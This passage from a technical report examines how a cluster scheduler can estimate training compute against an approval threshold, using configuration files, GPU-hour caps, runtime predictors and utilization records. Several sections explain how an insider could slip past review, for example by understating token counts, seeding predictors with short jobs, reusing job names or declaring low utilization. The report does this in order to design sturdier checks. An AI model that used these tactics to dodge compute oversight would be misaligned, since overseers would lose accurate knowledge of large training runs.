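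For most developers, calculating compute from the configuration is probably the best default, with a traced training step as a check on unfamiliar designs. If the two estimates differ by more than attention and recomputation can explain, a person should review the job.

### When the job departs from its file

All these methods can estimate the compute per step well, but they take the number of steps from the user's plan. With attention included, the example crosses the threshold at 11.1 trillion tokens, or about 663,000 steps. A user could raise the number of steps from 596,000 to that level by editing one number after the check. The service can prevent late edits by storing a copy of the configuration and launching the job from it, but the user's program can still ignore the copy.

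When a job resumes from a checkpoint, the estimate can be misleading even if every number in the file is correct. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and a new job trains it on another 4 trillion. The estimate for the job is 1.8×10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold, but the whole run uses 5.4×10^24. If the file instead lists the run's full 12 trillion tokens, the estimate is right for the run but three times too high for the job. The service therefore needs data on whether a job starts from a checkpoint and how much compute went into that checkpoint, and an ordinary configuration file may not include the compute figure.

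### Comparing the plan with the GPU-hours

The configuration estimate is still useful when the file may be false, because the user also has to request enough GPU-hours to do the real work. Dividing the configuration estimate by the ceiling estimate gives the implied utilization, which was 40% for the example before counting attention. Erben and colleagues recommend this kind of cross-check, and the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. The table applies the check to various plans that all request 4,096 H100s for 30 days, as in the example. The rows for dense models include attention, counting half the pairs.

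| Plan in the file | Configuration estimate (FLOP) | Implied utilization | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 70B, 1 trillion tokens | 4.5×10^23 | 4% | Request far too large for the plan |
| Dense 70B, 3 trillion tokens | 1.3×10^24 | 13% | Padded time limit, slow code or a false token count |
| Dense 70B, 8 trillion tokens | 3.6×10^24 | 34% | Ordinary |
| Dense 70B, 10 trillion tokens | 4.5×10^24 | 43% | Ordinary |
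| Dense 70B, 20 trillion tokens | 9.0×10^24 | 86% | Job can't finish in time |
| Mixture of experts, 40B active, 10 trillion tokens | 2.4×10^24 | 23% | Low but possible |
| Same model, all 400B parameters counted | 2.4×10^25 | 229% | Wrong parameter count |

The example's 43% utilization is plausible. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs, and Meta reached 38% to 43% on Llama 3 405B. Utilization figures are comparable only if they are calculated with attention counted the same way. NVIDIA reports 51% for Llama 3 70B on 128 H100s, which would be about 48% if only half the attention pairs were counted.

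The test catches large discrepancies but misses moderate ones. A user who plans to cross the threshold can declare 8 trillion tokens, which implies an ordinary-looking utilization of 34%. If the cluster actually reaches 50%, the job can process 11.7 trillion tokens in its 30 days and use 5.2×10^24 FLOP. If the service accepts any utilization from 30% to 50%, a user can understate the total by up to 40%. Declaring 16-bit arithmetic but training in 8-bit allows an even larger understatement.

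A larger understatement is harder to get away with. If the user declares 3 trillion tokens, the implied utilization is 13%, and the service can ask the user to cut the time limit to ten days. That is enough time for the declared plan at 40% utilization, so an honest user loses nothing by agreeing. In ten days the job can perform at most 3.5×10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, so it can't cross the threshold in that number format even if the configuration file is false.

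## Can anyone predict how long the job will run?

The ceiling estimate assumes that a job runs until its time limit, but many jobs finish much sooner. A reliable forecast of the running time would let the scheduler put a smaller L into N·L·H·U and send fewer harmless jobs to the approvers. Researchers have built runtime predictors since the 1990s, mainly to shorten queues. The predictors do that well, but they are too inaccurate to tell whether a job near the threshold will exceed it, and users can influence them too easily.

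A user's requested run time, a predictor's forecast and the scheduler's enforced limit are easy to confuse, but only the limit restricts the job. Slurm normally uses the requested time as the limit, and people then read the same number as a forecast. In the example, the user requests 30 days and Slurm enforces that limit, but at 50% utilization the job would finish on day 24.

### Why reading the code isn't enough

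For some programs, the scheduler could work out the running time from the code. A loop of exactly 596,000 training steps takes about 596,000 times as long as one step, apart from interruptions. But no method can do this for every program, because no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. If a checker could tell, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

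Training programs are rarely that contrived, but they may also lack a fixed end. A program might train a model until its error on test data stops falling, and usually the only way to find out when that will happen is to run the training.

An enforced cap on GPU-hours makes it unnecessary to predict when the job will finish. The approvers only need to know whether the job can use more than a certain number of GPU-hours, and the cap ensures that it can't, whatever program it runs.

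### What supercomputer users request

Schedulers began requiring users to request a run time because of backfilling, which fills gaps in the schedule with smaller jobs. Suppose the first job in the queue needs 800 GPUs, and only 400 are free until another job ends at 6 pm. The scheduler reserves 6 pm for the large job and can start smaller jobs that will finish before then. At 3 pm it can start a two-hour job on 300 GPUs, but not a five-hour one. Backfilling therefore requires an estimate of how long each job will take, and the scheduler kills jobs that exceed their requested time so that they don't delay the large job.

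Users tend to request too much time, since they lose the job if it overruns, while a generous request only adds some waiting. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson found in *Modeling User Runtime Estimates* (2005) that 90% of jobs requested one of about 20 round values, such as ten minutes or one hour. At one site, 24% of jobs requested the maximum of 18 hours. The share of requested time that successful jobs used was spread about evenly from almost none to almost all.

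The same researchers tested a remedy in *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates* (2007). The scheduler still killed any job that reached the running time its user had requested, but it planned with its own prediction, the average running time of that user's last two finished jobs. If a job outlasted its prediction, or the user had no finished jobs, the scheduler planned with the requested time instead.

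They simulated this scheme on logs from four supercomputers, recorded between 1996 and 2003. To measure accuracy, they divided the shorter of the predicted and actual times by the longer. Users' requests averaged 31% to 47% on this measure, and the predictions 60% to 62%. Average waiting times fell by 10% to 26%. When the scheduler also gave the shortest jobs priority in backfilling, waits fell by 23% on average across the four logs, compared with 22% for perfect predictions. (Perfect predictions did better on a measure that gives more weight to short jobs, with a 47% improvement against 37%.)

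A scheduler can therefore get most of the benefit of accurate predictions from quite rough ones, so shorter queues are weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

Up to 10% of jobs in these logs ran past their requested time, most by less than a minute, but some for much longer and for unknown reasons. An extra minute would add only 2.4×10^20 FLOP to the example, about 0.005% of the threshold, but longer overruns would be worth investigating.

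Machine learning has improved runtime predictions, but they are still not safe to use as time limits. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (Romero-Ugalde, Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues, 2026) used more than 35 million jobs from two supercomputers, Fugaku and Eagle. The best predictor, a set of neural networks, was wrong by an average of 88 minutes on Fugaku and 99 on Eagle. For jobs that matched one from the previous month, the error was about half as large. If the scheduler had used these predictions as time limits, it would have killed 41% of the Fugaku jobs and 32% of the Eagle jobs, all of which had finished successfully. Even with every prediction multiplied by 1.5, it would have killed about 20% of jobs.

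*SafeWall* (Xu, Papka and Lan, 2026) explains how a predictor can be accurate on average and still fail this often. Standard training penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so the prediction may be too low for nearly half of all jobs. SafeWall adds a safety margin based on past errors. When a user has too little history, it uses the time they requested instead, which was necessary for 15% of jobs on Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory.

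### Predictions from past jobs on GPU clusters

Requested run times are unreliable on GPU clusters too. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) covers 7,399 jobs monitored on a university cluster for ten days in fall 2024. Only about 20% of the requested times were within a factor of two of the actual time. 34% of jobs hit their time limit, so many users had requested too little time. Some had done so on purpose, for example because their jobs save checkpoints and run until the limit.

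*Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to better estimate how long a job will run. The scheduler can multiply the time per step by the number of steps in the configuration, or it can predict from similar past jobs. In the example, a step takes about 4.35 seconds at 40% utilization, so 596,000 steps take 30 days. According to the paper, multiplying is unreliable where many jobs fail or users often cancel them.

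For an approval rule, predicting the job's length by timing a step adds little to the configuration estimate, because both methods take the number of steps from the same file. The timing doesn't improve the estimate of total compute either, since a slow step performs the same training operations as a fast one. A prediction from past jobs is at least partly independent of the file.

Past jobs are informative because users repeat themselves. In the cluster that *DeepShare* (2026) analyzes, 78% of users repeatedly submitted jobs with similar characteristics and durations. An early system built on this regularity came from Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*. They studied 3.36 million jobs from 2020 in Helios, a datacenter of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, and predicted each job's GPU time as

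N × (λ·R + (1 − λ)·M)

N is the number of GPUs, R is an average duration from similar past jobs, M is the prediction of a machine-learning model, and λ sets the relative weights of R and M. To calculate R, the system looks for earlier jobs by the same user with similar names and gives recent ones more weight. If the job name is new, it averages the user's jobs with the same number of GPUs. If the user is new, it averages everyone's jobs with that number of GPUs.

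The result is a forecast in GPU-hours, the unit an approval cap uses. Hu and colleagues judged the forecast by its effect on scheduling when jobs with the lowest predicted GPU time ran first. In simulations of one cluster, the average time from submission to completion fell from 15.6 hours to 2.4. Running the shortest jobs first with perfect knowledge of their durations gave almost the same average.

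In *Prediction-Assisted Online Distributed Deep Learning Workload Scheduling in GPU Clusters*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) predict the number of training steps instead. Their scheduler groups recurring jobs by details such as the user, the dataset and the command. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, then predicts the number from the group and the user. They trained it on the first 80% of a log of 758,223 jobs from a cluster with 6,000 GPUs, and it predicted about 60% of jobs correctly. In a small test, total completion time was 7% longer than with perfect predictions.

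For a job unlike any in its records, the scheduler predicts zero steps. This is reasonable for scheduling because a new job is often a short experiment, and starting it quickly does little harm if the guess is wrong. The same default would make an approval rule fail for new kinds of jobs. If the example job were the first of its kind, its predicted total would be 0 FLOP, which is below any approval threshold.

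### The PreRun benchmark

The predictors above rely on who submitted a job and what that person ran before. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) introduces PreRun, a benchmark that tests predictions made from a description of the job itself. The team assembled 801 training records and 1,884 inference (using a finished model) records from its own runs on a university cluster. Each record pairs a measured time with what a user would know beforehand, such as the model, batch size, number of steps and type of GPU.

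The researchers compared simple statistical methods with three large language models: Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus 5.5. They prompted each language model with the description and either no examples or five examples with measured times, and required a number as output. The statistical methods included linear regression, a random forest, LightGBM (which builds decision trees one after another) and a lookup of the most similar past run. As a baseline, the researchers predicted the median time for every run.

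The table gives the results for 166 training runs that the researchers kept out of the fitting data. Of these, 121 used a custom training script. The other 45 used Trainer, a standard tool from Hugging Face, to fine-tune language models.

| Predictor | Custom scripts: average error | Custom scripts: within a factor of two | Trainer: average error | Trainer: within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
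| Median time | 150% | 43% | 51% | 80% |
| Linear regression | 31% | 92% | 28% | 98% |
| Random forest | 36% | 84% | 33% | 100% |
| LightGBM | 46% | 87% | 28% | 100% |
| Most similar past run | 53% | 54% | 46% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no examples | 505% | 31% | 39% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, five examples | 372% | 21% | 38% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no examples | 238% | 30% | 69% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five examples | 330% | 26% | 64% | 56% |
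| Claude Opus 5.5, no examples | 27% | 93% | 41% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, five examples | 39% | 92% | 20% | 98% |

The average errors leave out runs for which a method gave no valid answer. For instance, the lookup found a comparable past run for only 80 of the 121 custom scripts.

Claude had the lowest error in both groups. Giving it five examples halved its error on Trainer runs but increased it on custom scripts. Linear regression was nearly as accurate on custom scripts and needs almost no computing power. The two smaller language models were often off by more than a factor of two.

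The inference comparison used 1,503 of the 1,884 records, because the researchers had already looked at the other 381 in earlier work. Statistical methods did best where they had many similar runs to learn from. For the model computations in generating text, LightGBM's average error was 7%, compared with 15% for Claude with five examples. For single forward passes, LightGBM's error was 29% and Claude's was 21%.

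The researchers also timed 64 text-generation setups under controlled conditions and held 16 back for a final test. On those 16, LightGBM and the random forest were wrong by about 5%. Claude was wrong by 19% without examples and by 8% with five. Without examples, Qwen underestimated the times by 99% and GPT-OSS by 90%.

A separate test calculated the time for a forward pass from the number of operations, the memory traffic and the GPU's peak rates. The result was 56% too low on average, as expected from a formula that assumes the hardware runs at its peak. A correction learned from past runs reduced the average error to 14%.

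The training results come from a narrow set of jobs. The archive held 1,041 training records, but the comparison kept only single-GPU, single-process runs with a usable configuration and evidence that they had finished. Errors of a few minutes amounted to 20% to 40% of the running time, so these jobs probably lasted minutes rather than days. None had to coordinate thousands of GPUs or recover from a hardware failure weeks into the run. Earlier data cleaning had also removed some runs that took much more or less time than similar ones, which probably made the remaining runs easier to predict.

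Even if these error rates held for the example job, they would be too high to check it against the threshold. If a forecast of 4.2×10^24 FLOP is 16% too low, the true total reaches the threshold, and the best average error on training runs was 20%. The scheduler would also have to predict utilization to convert a predicted duration into FLOP, which adds another source of error.

### Why good averages say little about a very large job

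Most jobs are small, so a predictor's average error mostly reflects how well it predicts small jobs. In DeepShare's cluster, short jobs made up 62% of submissions but used 11% of GPU-hours. Suppose a predictor has an average error of 10% on 100,000 jobs a year. If it predicts one day for five jobs that each run for 30 days, its average error rises only to 10.004%. The error on an underestimated job can't exceed 100%, so a predictor can badly underestimate every job that matters and still have a low average error.

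The largest jobs also have the fewest precedents. The biggest job in the Helios logs used 2,048 GPUs, half as many as the example. If a new user had submitted the example there, Hu and colleagues' method would have needed the average duration of past jobs with 4,096 GPUs, and there were none. A random forest averages past outcomes, so it can't predict a run longer than the longest in its training data.

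The precedents that do exist can be misleading. Among Helios jobs with 64 or more GPUs, users cancelled roughly 70%, and fewer than a quarter completed. Some users cancelled because they had the result they wanted, others because the run was going badly. A predictor trained on those jobs will tend to underestimate how long a job runs when nobody cancels it.

Showing that a predictor works at this scale would also take a long time. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running only jobs the size of the example could complete about 59 of them in a year. If the predictor classified all 59 correctly, that would be just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 5% of such jobs.

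### Users with a reason to understate

A predictor built for scheduling learns from users who mostly want their jobs to finish. An insider trying to avoid review has a different aim and controls many of the predictor's inputs. The insider could run two one-hour jobs before submitting the 30-day job, and the 2007 predictor would then predict one hour for it. The Helios method relies partly on job names, so the insider could reuse the name of a series of short tests. Luo and colleagues' scheduler would predict zero steps for an unfamiliar command. For a familiar command, it would base its prediction on earlier jobs, even if the configuration file the command reads had changed completely.

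The enforced limit doesn't have this weakness, because a user who requests less time gets less time. Predictions can therefore reduce false alarms if the scheduler uses them only to shorten time limits, never to clear a job by themselves. Romero-Ugalde and colleagues propose a cautious rule of this kind. The scheduler halves the limit if the predicted time is less than a tenth of the requested time, and otherwise leaves it alone. For jobs that don't match any in the recent records, it first multiplies the prediction by 1.5. In their tests, this rule cut off fewer than 1% of jobs.

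Suppose a user requests 2,048 H100s for 30 days, and the predicted runtime is two days. The request is for 1.47 million GPU-hours, just above the 16-bit cap of 1.4 million. Halving the time limit to 15 days reduces the request to 0.74 million GPU-hours, so the job can start without review. If the forecast is wrong and the job is still running after 15 days, the scheduler kills it. By then the job can have used at most 2.6×10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, about half the threshold.

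## How far do the accelerators used and their utilization depart from what was declared?

Even with an enforced time limit, two numbers in N·L·H·U remain uncertain: how many accelerators the job will actually use (N) and their utilization (U). The scheduler allocates the accelerators, so it can always replace an uncertain count with a maximum. It has no such control over utilization, which ranges from under 20% to 56% in training reports published since mid-2025. That range could put the example job on either side of the threshold.

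### Jobs that change size

Some training programs keep running when servers (nodes) join or leave. The user launches such an elastic job by giving a minimum and a maximum number of nodes, according to PyTorch's *Quickstart*. PyTorch treats a failed node as a change of membership, so the remaining nodes can regroup and continue. One example in the PyTorch manual runs on one to four nodes and tolerates up to three membership changes or failures.

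Suppose the user in the example declares a range of 1,024 to 4,096 H100s and keeps the 30-day limit. At the maximum, the ceiling is still 1.05×10^25 FLOP, about twice the approval threshold. At the minimum, it is

1,024 × 2,592,000 × 989×10^12 = 2.6×10^24 FLOP

That is about half the threshold. If the scheduler checked only the minimum, the job could start without approval and then grow to four times that size, so the check must use the maximum. The average size of past elastic jobs might be a better forecast, but it doesn't limit how large a job can grow, and an insider could wait for a holiday when most of the cluster is free. An honest user who doesn't need the upper part of the range can lower the maximum. A maximum of 1,944 GPUs (243 servers with eight each) puts the ceiling just below the threshold.

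Engineers also change the number of machines on purpose during training. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, adds machines as it lengthens a model's training sequences, for example from 8,000 tokens to 256,000, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, whose reinforcement learning took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GB300s, a recent NVIDIA chip. Most of these GPUs generated text for the others to train on, and the ratio between the two groups varied from 3.9:1 to 5.4:1. If the total stayed constant, the number of GPUs doing the training varied between about 1,600 and 2,100. Reflection AI resized the training group across five configurations without losing the state of the training.

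A scheduler that allows resizing has to repeat the check whenever a job grows, adding the compute the job has already used to the most it could still use. If the example job starts on 1,024 GPUs, its ceiling at submission is 2.6×10^24 FLOP. If it expands to 4,096 GPUs after ten days, the ceiling rises to 1,024 × 10 + 4,096 × 20 = 92,160 GPU-days, or 7.9×10^24 FLOP.

### Spare nodes and substituted chips

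Operators of large jobs often keep spare machines ready because hardware fails frequently. In ByteDance's system, a standby machine starts up fully, then waits until another machine drops out. Wan and colleagues choose the number of standbys to cover 99% of cases, which means two for a job on 128 machines, three for 512 and four for 1,024. Three spare servers would add 24 GPUs to the example job and raise its ceiling by 0.6%.

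Reflection AI keeps a larger reserve. It assigns a job 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and uses the other eight for lower-priority work until they are needed for the main job. Its 6,144 GPUs for pretraining (the main training phase, on general text) therefore occupied 96 racks, which held another 768 GPUs in reserve, equal to 12.5% of the number assigned to the job.

A spare that only replaces a failed machine doesn't increase the number of accelerators working at once. But if the spares are part of the job's allocation, the user's program controls what they do, so the scheduler should count them. It should also count machines with a different role. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning system that replaces a failed training machine with one that was generating text.

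The type of chip can also differ from what the approvers expect. According to SchedMD, Slurm administrators can label nodes with features, and users can then request nodes by label. A sample request in Debian's copy of the manual asks for nodes that are all on one rack, which can be any of four. If administrators had labelled nodes by chip, a user could similarly request "H100 or B200". The example job's ceiling would then be 1.05×10^25 FLOP on H100s and 2.4×10^25 FLOP on B200s. At submission, the check should use the fastest chip listed in the request. It can run again once Slurm has selected the nodes and the chip type is known.

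### Accelerators that are allocated but not working

A job holds its accelerators from allocation, but training starts later. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) profiled more than 28,000 jobs on a ByteDance cluster over one week. Jobs with more than 100 GPUs typically took six to seven minutes to start. Jobs usually queued for about 100 seconds before they held any hardware. The rest of the time went into loading the program, installing software and reading the checkpoint, and every server had to wait for the slowest one. On one cluster, startup wasted more than 4,700 GPU-hours in one day.

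Seven minutes is only 0.02% of a 30-day job, but large jobs restart often. One job on 4,864 GPUs went through 26 full startups in 21 hours. At six minutes each, the startups would have taken 12% of that time. A single startup can also take much longer. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an initialization that took more than eight hours, for a model with 102 billion parameters trained on 60 servers with B200s.

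Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, analyzed 40.1 million job records from an Alibaba cluster with about 38,000 machines and found that 52.7% of the jobs never became ready. A job was ready once it had its GPUs, had loaded its software and could begin computing. All but one of the jobs that never became ready were on a machine with enough GPUs for the request. Zhang and Liao call this ineffective occupancy.

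Zhang and Liao then trained a model to predict whether a job would become ready, using nine attributes that a scheduler knows before the job starts, such as the type of job, the type of GPU and the declared duration. Given one job that became ready and one that didn't, the model ranked them correctly about 82% of the time. They used the model in a simulation that replayed past jobs and first admitted those most likely to become ready. This reduced the share of the cluster's GPUs held by jobs that never became ready from 43.6% to 27.2%. Perfect predictions would have reduced it to 18.3%. They assumed that a job's outcome doesn't depend on when it starts, which may not hold if, for example, many jobs load their software at once.

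The fact that about half of all jobs never become ready does not justify halving the ceiling estimate. The 52.7% is a share of records, not of GPU-hours, and 78% of the records are requests for a single GPU. Only 7.4% of the jobs were training jobs, and 91.6% of those became ready, compared with 42% of the offline inference jobs, which made up about 80% of the total. More importantly, a job that becomes ready can use its whole allocation. Flagging a job that never becomes ready does little harm, because it performs no training operations.

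### What lowers utilization

During training, GPUs lose much of their time waiting for each other because they have to exchange parameters and gradients at every step. This takes about 10% to 15% of their time on 64 GPUs, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The same guide warns that assigning nodes at random on a 512-GPU cluster can make a job two to three times slower by congesting the network. Communication overhead tends to grow as hardware is added. For the 102-billion-parameter model mentioned above, *From Detection to Recovery* cites a drop in throughput from 5,500 tokens per second to 4,267 (presumably per GPU) when the job grew from 16 servers to 60, before engineers retuned it.

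Pipeline gaps are another cause. Many programs split a model's layers into stages on different GPUs, which pass data along like an assembly line. The last stage is idle until the first data arrive, and the first stage is idle while the last data move through. With s equally fast stages and m small batches per training step, the idle share is

(s − 1) / (m + s − 1)

Four stages and 12 small batches give 3/15, or 20%. The guide's figure for four stages is 15% to 25%.

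Memory traffic is a particular problem for small models, because their matrices require too little arithmetic to keep the chip busy while it moves data. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models trained on the same four H100s. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reached only 12% utilization. Utilization was highest for the mid-sized models and lower again for the largest, which has 6 billion parameters.

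One slow worker, or straggler, can hold up all the others. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, studied 3,079 ByteDance jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They used records of each operation to simulate how long a job would have taken if all its workers had been equally fast. Stragglers had made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower, and the worst-affected jobs wasted 45% of their resources. Common causes were uneven work across pipeline stages, differences in sequence length, and pauses to clear unused memory. Faulty hardware was rarely the cause. Larger jobs were not noticeably worse affected.

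Training also loses time to failures. Reflection AI recorded 103 recoveries during the 21.9 days of Beam's pretraining. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step, then another 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal utilization. Ordinary software problems can waste just as much time. On about 6,000 GPUs, collecting statistics took 15 seconds per step until the company rewrote that code.

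### What raises it during a run

Utilization often rises during a long run because engineers keep improving the code. Wan and colleagues followed two ByteDance runs on 9,600 GPUs. One trained a dense model with more than 70 billion parameters for three months, and the other trained a mixture-of-experts model for one month. Both teams started with a simple version of the code and replaced it with faster versions. Utilization rose by a factor of 1.25 for the dense model and 1.58 for the mixture-of-experts model.

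A 1.25-fold increase in utilization could take the example job over the threshold. If the job runs at 40% utilization for the first week and 50% for the remaining 23 days, its average is 47.7% and its total is 5.0×10^24 FLOP. An accurate measurement from the beginning of a run, or from a short trial, can therefore be lower than the average for the whole run.

### Published figures

Recent reports give utilization figures from 8% to 56%. *EngGPT2* (2026), on an Italian language model, reports an average of 21% for the main training phase and 8% for a later phase on fewer GPUs. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish models for legal text, reports medians of about 19% to 21%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 56%. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports rates for NVIDIA's training software rather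 than utilization. The software reached 368×10^12 FLOP/s per GPU when training DeepSeek-V3 on H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 19% of the 8-bit peak or 37% of the 16-bit peak.

| Source | Hardware and number format | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI, 2026 | 6,144 GB300s, 16-bit | 18% on average, 21% when running steadily |
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, 2026 | 1,024 H100s, 8-bit | 19% |
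| *EngGPT2*, 2026 | Up to 512 GPUs | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| *Mecellem Models*, 2026 | Up to 400 H100s, 16-bit | 19% to 21% |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 2025 | H100s, 16-bit | 56% |
| Meta's Llama 3 405B, 2024 | Up to 16,384 H100s, 16-bit | 38% to 43% |

Older runs fall inside this range. Google reported 46% utilization for PaLM, its largest language model in 2022. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* argues that utilization in large published runs varied by less than a factor of two over six years. Epoch AI left utilization out of its analysis of what drives the growth in training compute because it had few data points and the trend was small. The recent figures vary more, by a factor of about three, probably because they include mixtures of experts, new chips and smaller teams.

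Some of the variation in utilization comes from how it is calculated. Reflection AI leaves attention out of its operation count. This hardly matters in pretraining, where attention took about 2% of the operations, but it matters much more for long sequences. The 7.7% utilization that the company reports for training on sequences of 512,000 tokens therefore understates the arithmetic its GPUs did. The choice of peak rate also affects the figure. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the throughput of 4-bit training by the 16-bit peak, and notes that the result can exceed 100%.

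Most published figures come from well-tuned runs, since few teams publish results from slow ones. NVIDIA's benchmarks also force the model to send equal numbers of tokens to every expert, which real training doesn't guarantee. On GB300s they reach 1,233×10^12 FLOP/s per GPU, while Beam's 21% works out at about 470×10^12 (for a different model, and perhaps in a different number format). Published figures are therefore a poor guide to a typical job. They are more useful for estimating how high utilization might go, which is what matters for catching large runs, although leading companies may have reached higher figures without publishing them.

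Beam also shows how far a hardware estimate can overshoot. The model has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so 6·P·D gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Running 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days at the 16-bit peak that Reflection AI uses, 2,250×10^12 FLOP/s, would give a ceiling of 2.6×10^25 FLOP, about eight times as much. Utilization averaged 18% while the program was executing training steps, and only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that the company kept. Their product, 14%, accounts for nearly all of the gap. Under the illustrative threshold of 5×10^24 FLOP, Beam's pretraining would not have needed approval, but it would have been flagged if the reviewer had assumed 40% utilization, which gives an estimate of 1.05×10^25 FLOP.

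### Which value should the check assume?

A check could assume 100% utilization, the highest utilization seen on that cluster, or the submitter's own figure. The table applies each assumption to the example job. The last two columns show whether the decision would be right if the job ran for all 30 days at an average utilization of 30% (3.2×10^24 FLOP in total) or 50% (5.3×10^24 FLOP).

| Assumed utilization | Estimate (FLOP) | Decision | If the job averages 30% | If the job averages 50% |
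|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.05×10^25 | Review | Needless flag | Correct |
| Cluster's highest, 56% | 5.9×10^24 | Review | Needless flag | Correct |
| Cluster's highest, 43% | 4.5×10^24 | Start | Correct | Missed |
| Submitter's figure, 40% | 4.2×10^24 | Start | Correct | Missed |

Overestimating utilization can only cause needless flags, while underestimating it can miss a large run. Assuming 100% utilization sets the estimate at the ceiling, which is more cautious than the hardware requires. *Deep Ignorance* puts the achievable maximum for an H100 at 794.5×10^12 FLOP/s, or 80% of the official peak. But better software may raise that maximum, whereas the official peak is fixed and anyone can look it up.

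Calculating the cap from the cluster's highest utilization figure, 56%, instead of 100% raises it from 1.4 million H100-hours to 2.5 million, which reduces false alarms. If every job actually ran at 40%, and doubling the size of a job halved the number of jobs at least that large, the share of flags that are false alarms would fall from 60% to 29%.

This method underestimates compute if the job's utilization exceeds the highest on record. If a cluster has trained only mixtures of experts at around 20%, the method gives 2.1×10^24 FLOP for the example job, and would fail to flag it if a dense model then ran at 50%. The developer should therefore use this method only if the record includes well-tuned dense models on the same chip and in the same number format, and should assume 100% for new hardware. The estimate also needs a margin for improvements during the run. Multiplying a record of 43%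 by the 1.25-fold gain that ByteDance achieved on its dense model gives 54%. The estimate for the example job is then 5.6×10^24 FLOP, which would send it to the approvers.

The submitter may well have the best forecast of utilization, having tuned the program and tested it on a few servers, but nothing holds the job to that forecast. An insider could halve the estimate by declaring 20% instead of 40%, and an honest engineer who declares 40% might find a way to reach 50% in the second week. A safer rule is to let the submitter's figure raise the assumed utilization but never lower it. On a cluster whose record is 56%, the check should use 60% if the submitter expects 60%, but still use 56% if the submitter expects 20%. The approvers can consider the lower figure when they review the job.

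## How should compute be counted when a run has no fixed end or spans many jobs?

The time limit caps the compute a single job can use, but a run's total is harder to bound. Many runs have no planned end, and long ones usually consist of many jobs, each of which may look small. An approval rule can handle both problems by giving every run a compute budget and attaching a running total of the compute used to the model's checkpoints.

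### Runs without a planned total

Whether a user has a total to declare depends partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Many developers raise it briefly at the start and then lower it along a cosine curve. For a step t after this warmup, *WSM* (2025), a paper on such schedules, gives the rate as

½ · peak rate · (1 + cos(π·(t − W) / (M − W)))

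W is the number of warmup steps and M is the number of steps in the whole run. The user must choose M before training starts, so the configuration contains the planned number of steps.

A warmup-stable-decay schedule doesn't require the total training length to be set at the start. The learning rate rises, stays constant, and falls only when the developer wants a finished model. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) uses this schedule partly because the final token budget might change. It finishes a model by copying the run and lowering the rate to zero on the copy, while the original can continue at the constant rate. *Puro-2B* (2026), which covers a small model trained at very low cost, describes the total token budget as commonly undetermined at the beginning. *Thomson* (2026) uses a rate proportional to 1/√t, which also doesn't depend on the final total, followed by a steeper decline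 at the end.

A cosine schedule somewhat limits a run to its declared number of steps, because the learning rate has fallen to zero by step M and further steps do little unless the user changes the schedule. With a constant rate, the user can add steps at any time without harming the model. But a warmup-stable-decay run normally needs its decay phase to produce a finished model, so a plan that stops during the constant phase probably describes only part of a run, and the check can prompt the user for the rest. This clue won't always be available, because WSM merges checkpoints instead of lowering the rate.

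Developers also resume training models they had already finished. *Apertus* (2025) reports about 6.74×10^24 FLOP for training a 70-billion-parameter Swiss open model on 15 trillion tokens. About a year later, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) described training it on roughly 2 trillion more tokens so that it could also take in images and audio. By 6·P·D, that added about 9×10^23 FLOP. The extra training stopped before the model had seen all the planned image and audio data, so even the plan for the extension didn't give the right total.

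Regular updates can gradually take a model over a threshold. If the example model finishes at 4.2×10^24 FLOP and the developer then trains it for one more day each month on the same cluster, it crosses the threshold in the sixth month, even though no monthly job uses more than 3% of the threshold.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Developers often stop when the scores stop improving, and they can't know in advance when that will be. The model also has to keep writing new answers, because each update changes what it would write. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with pretraining, where most of the compute goes into passes over fixed data.

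Generating text needs only forward passes, at about 2·P FLOP per token, while training on it takes the usual 6·P. The total is therefore

C = 2·P·G + 6·P·K

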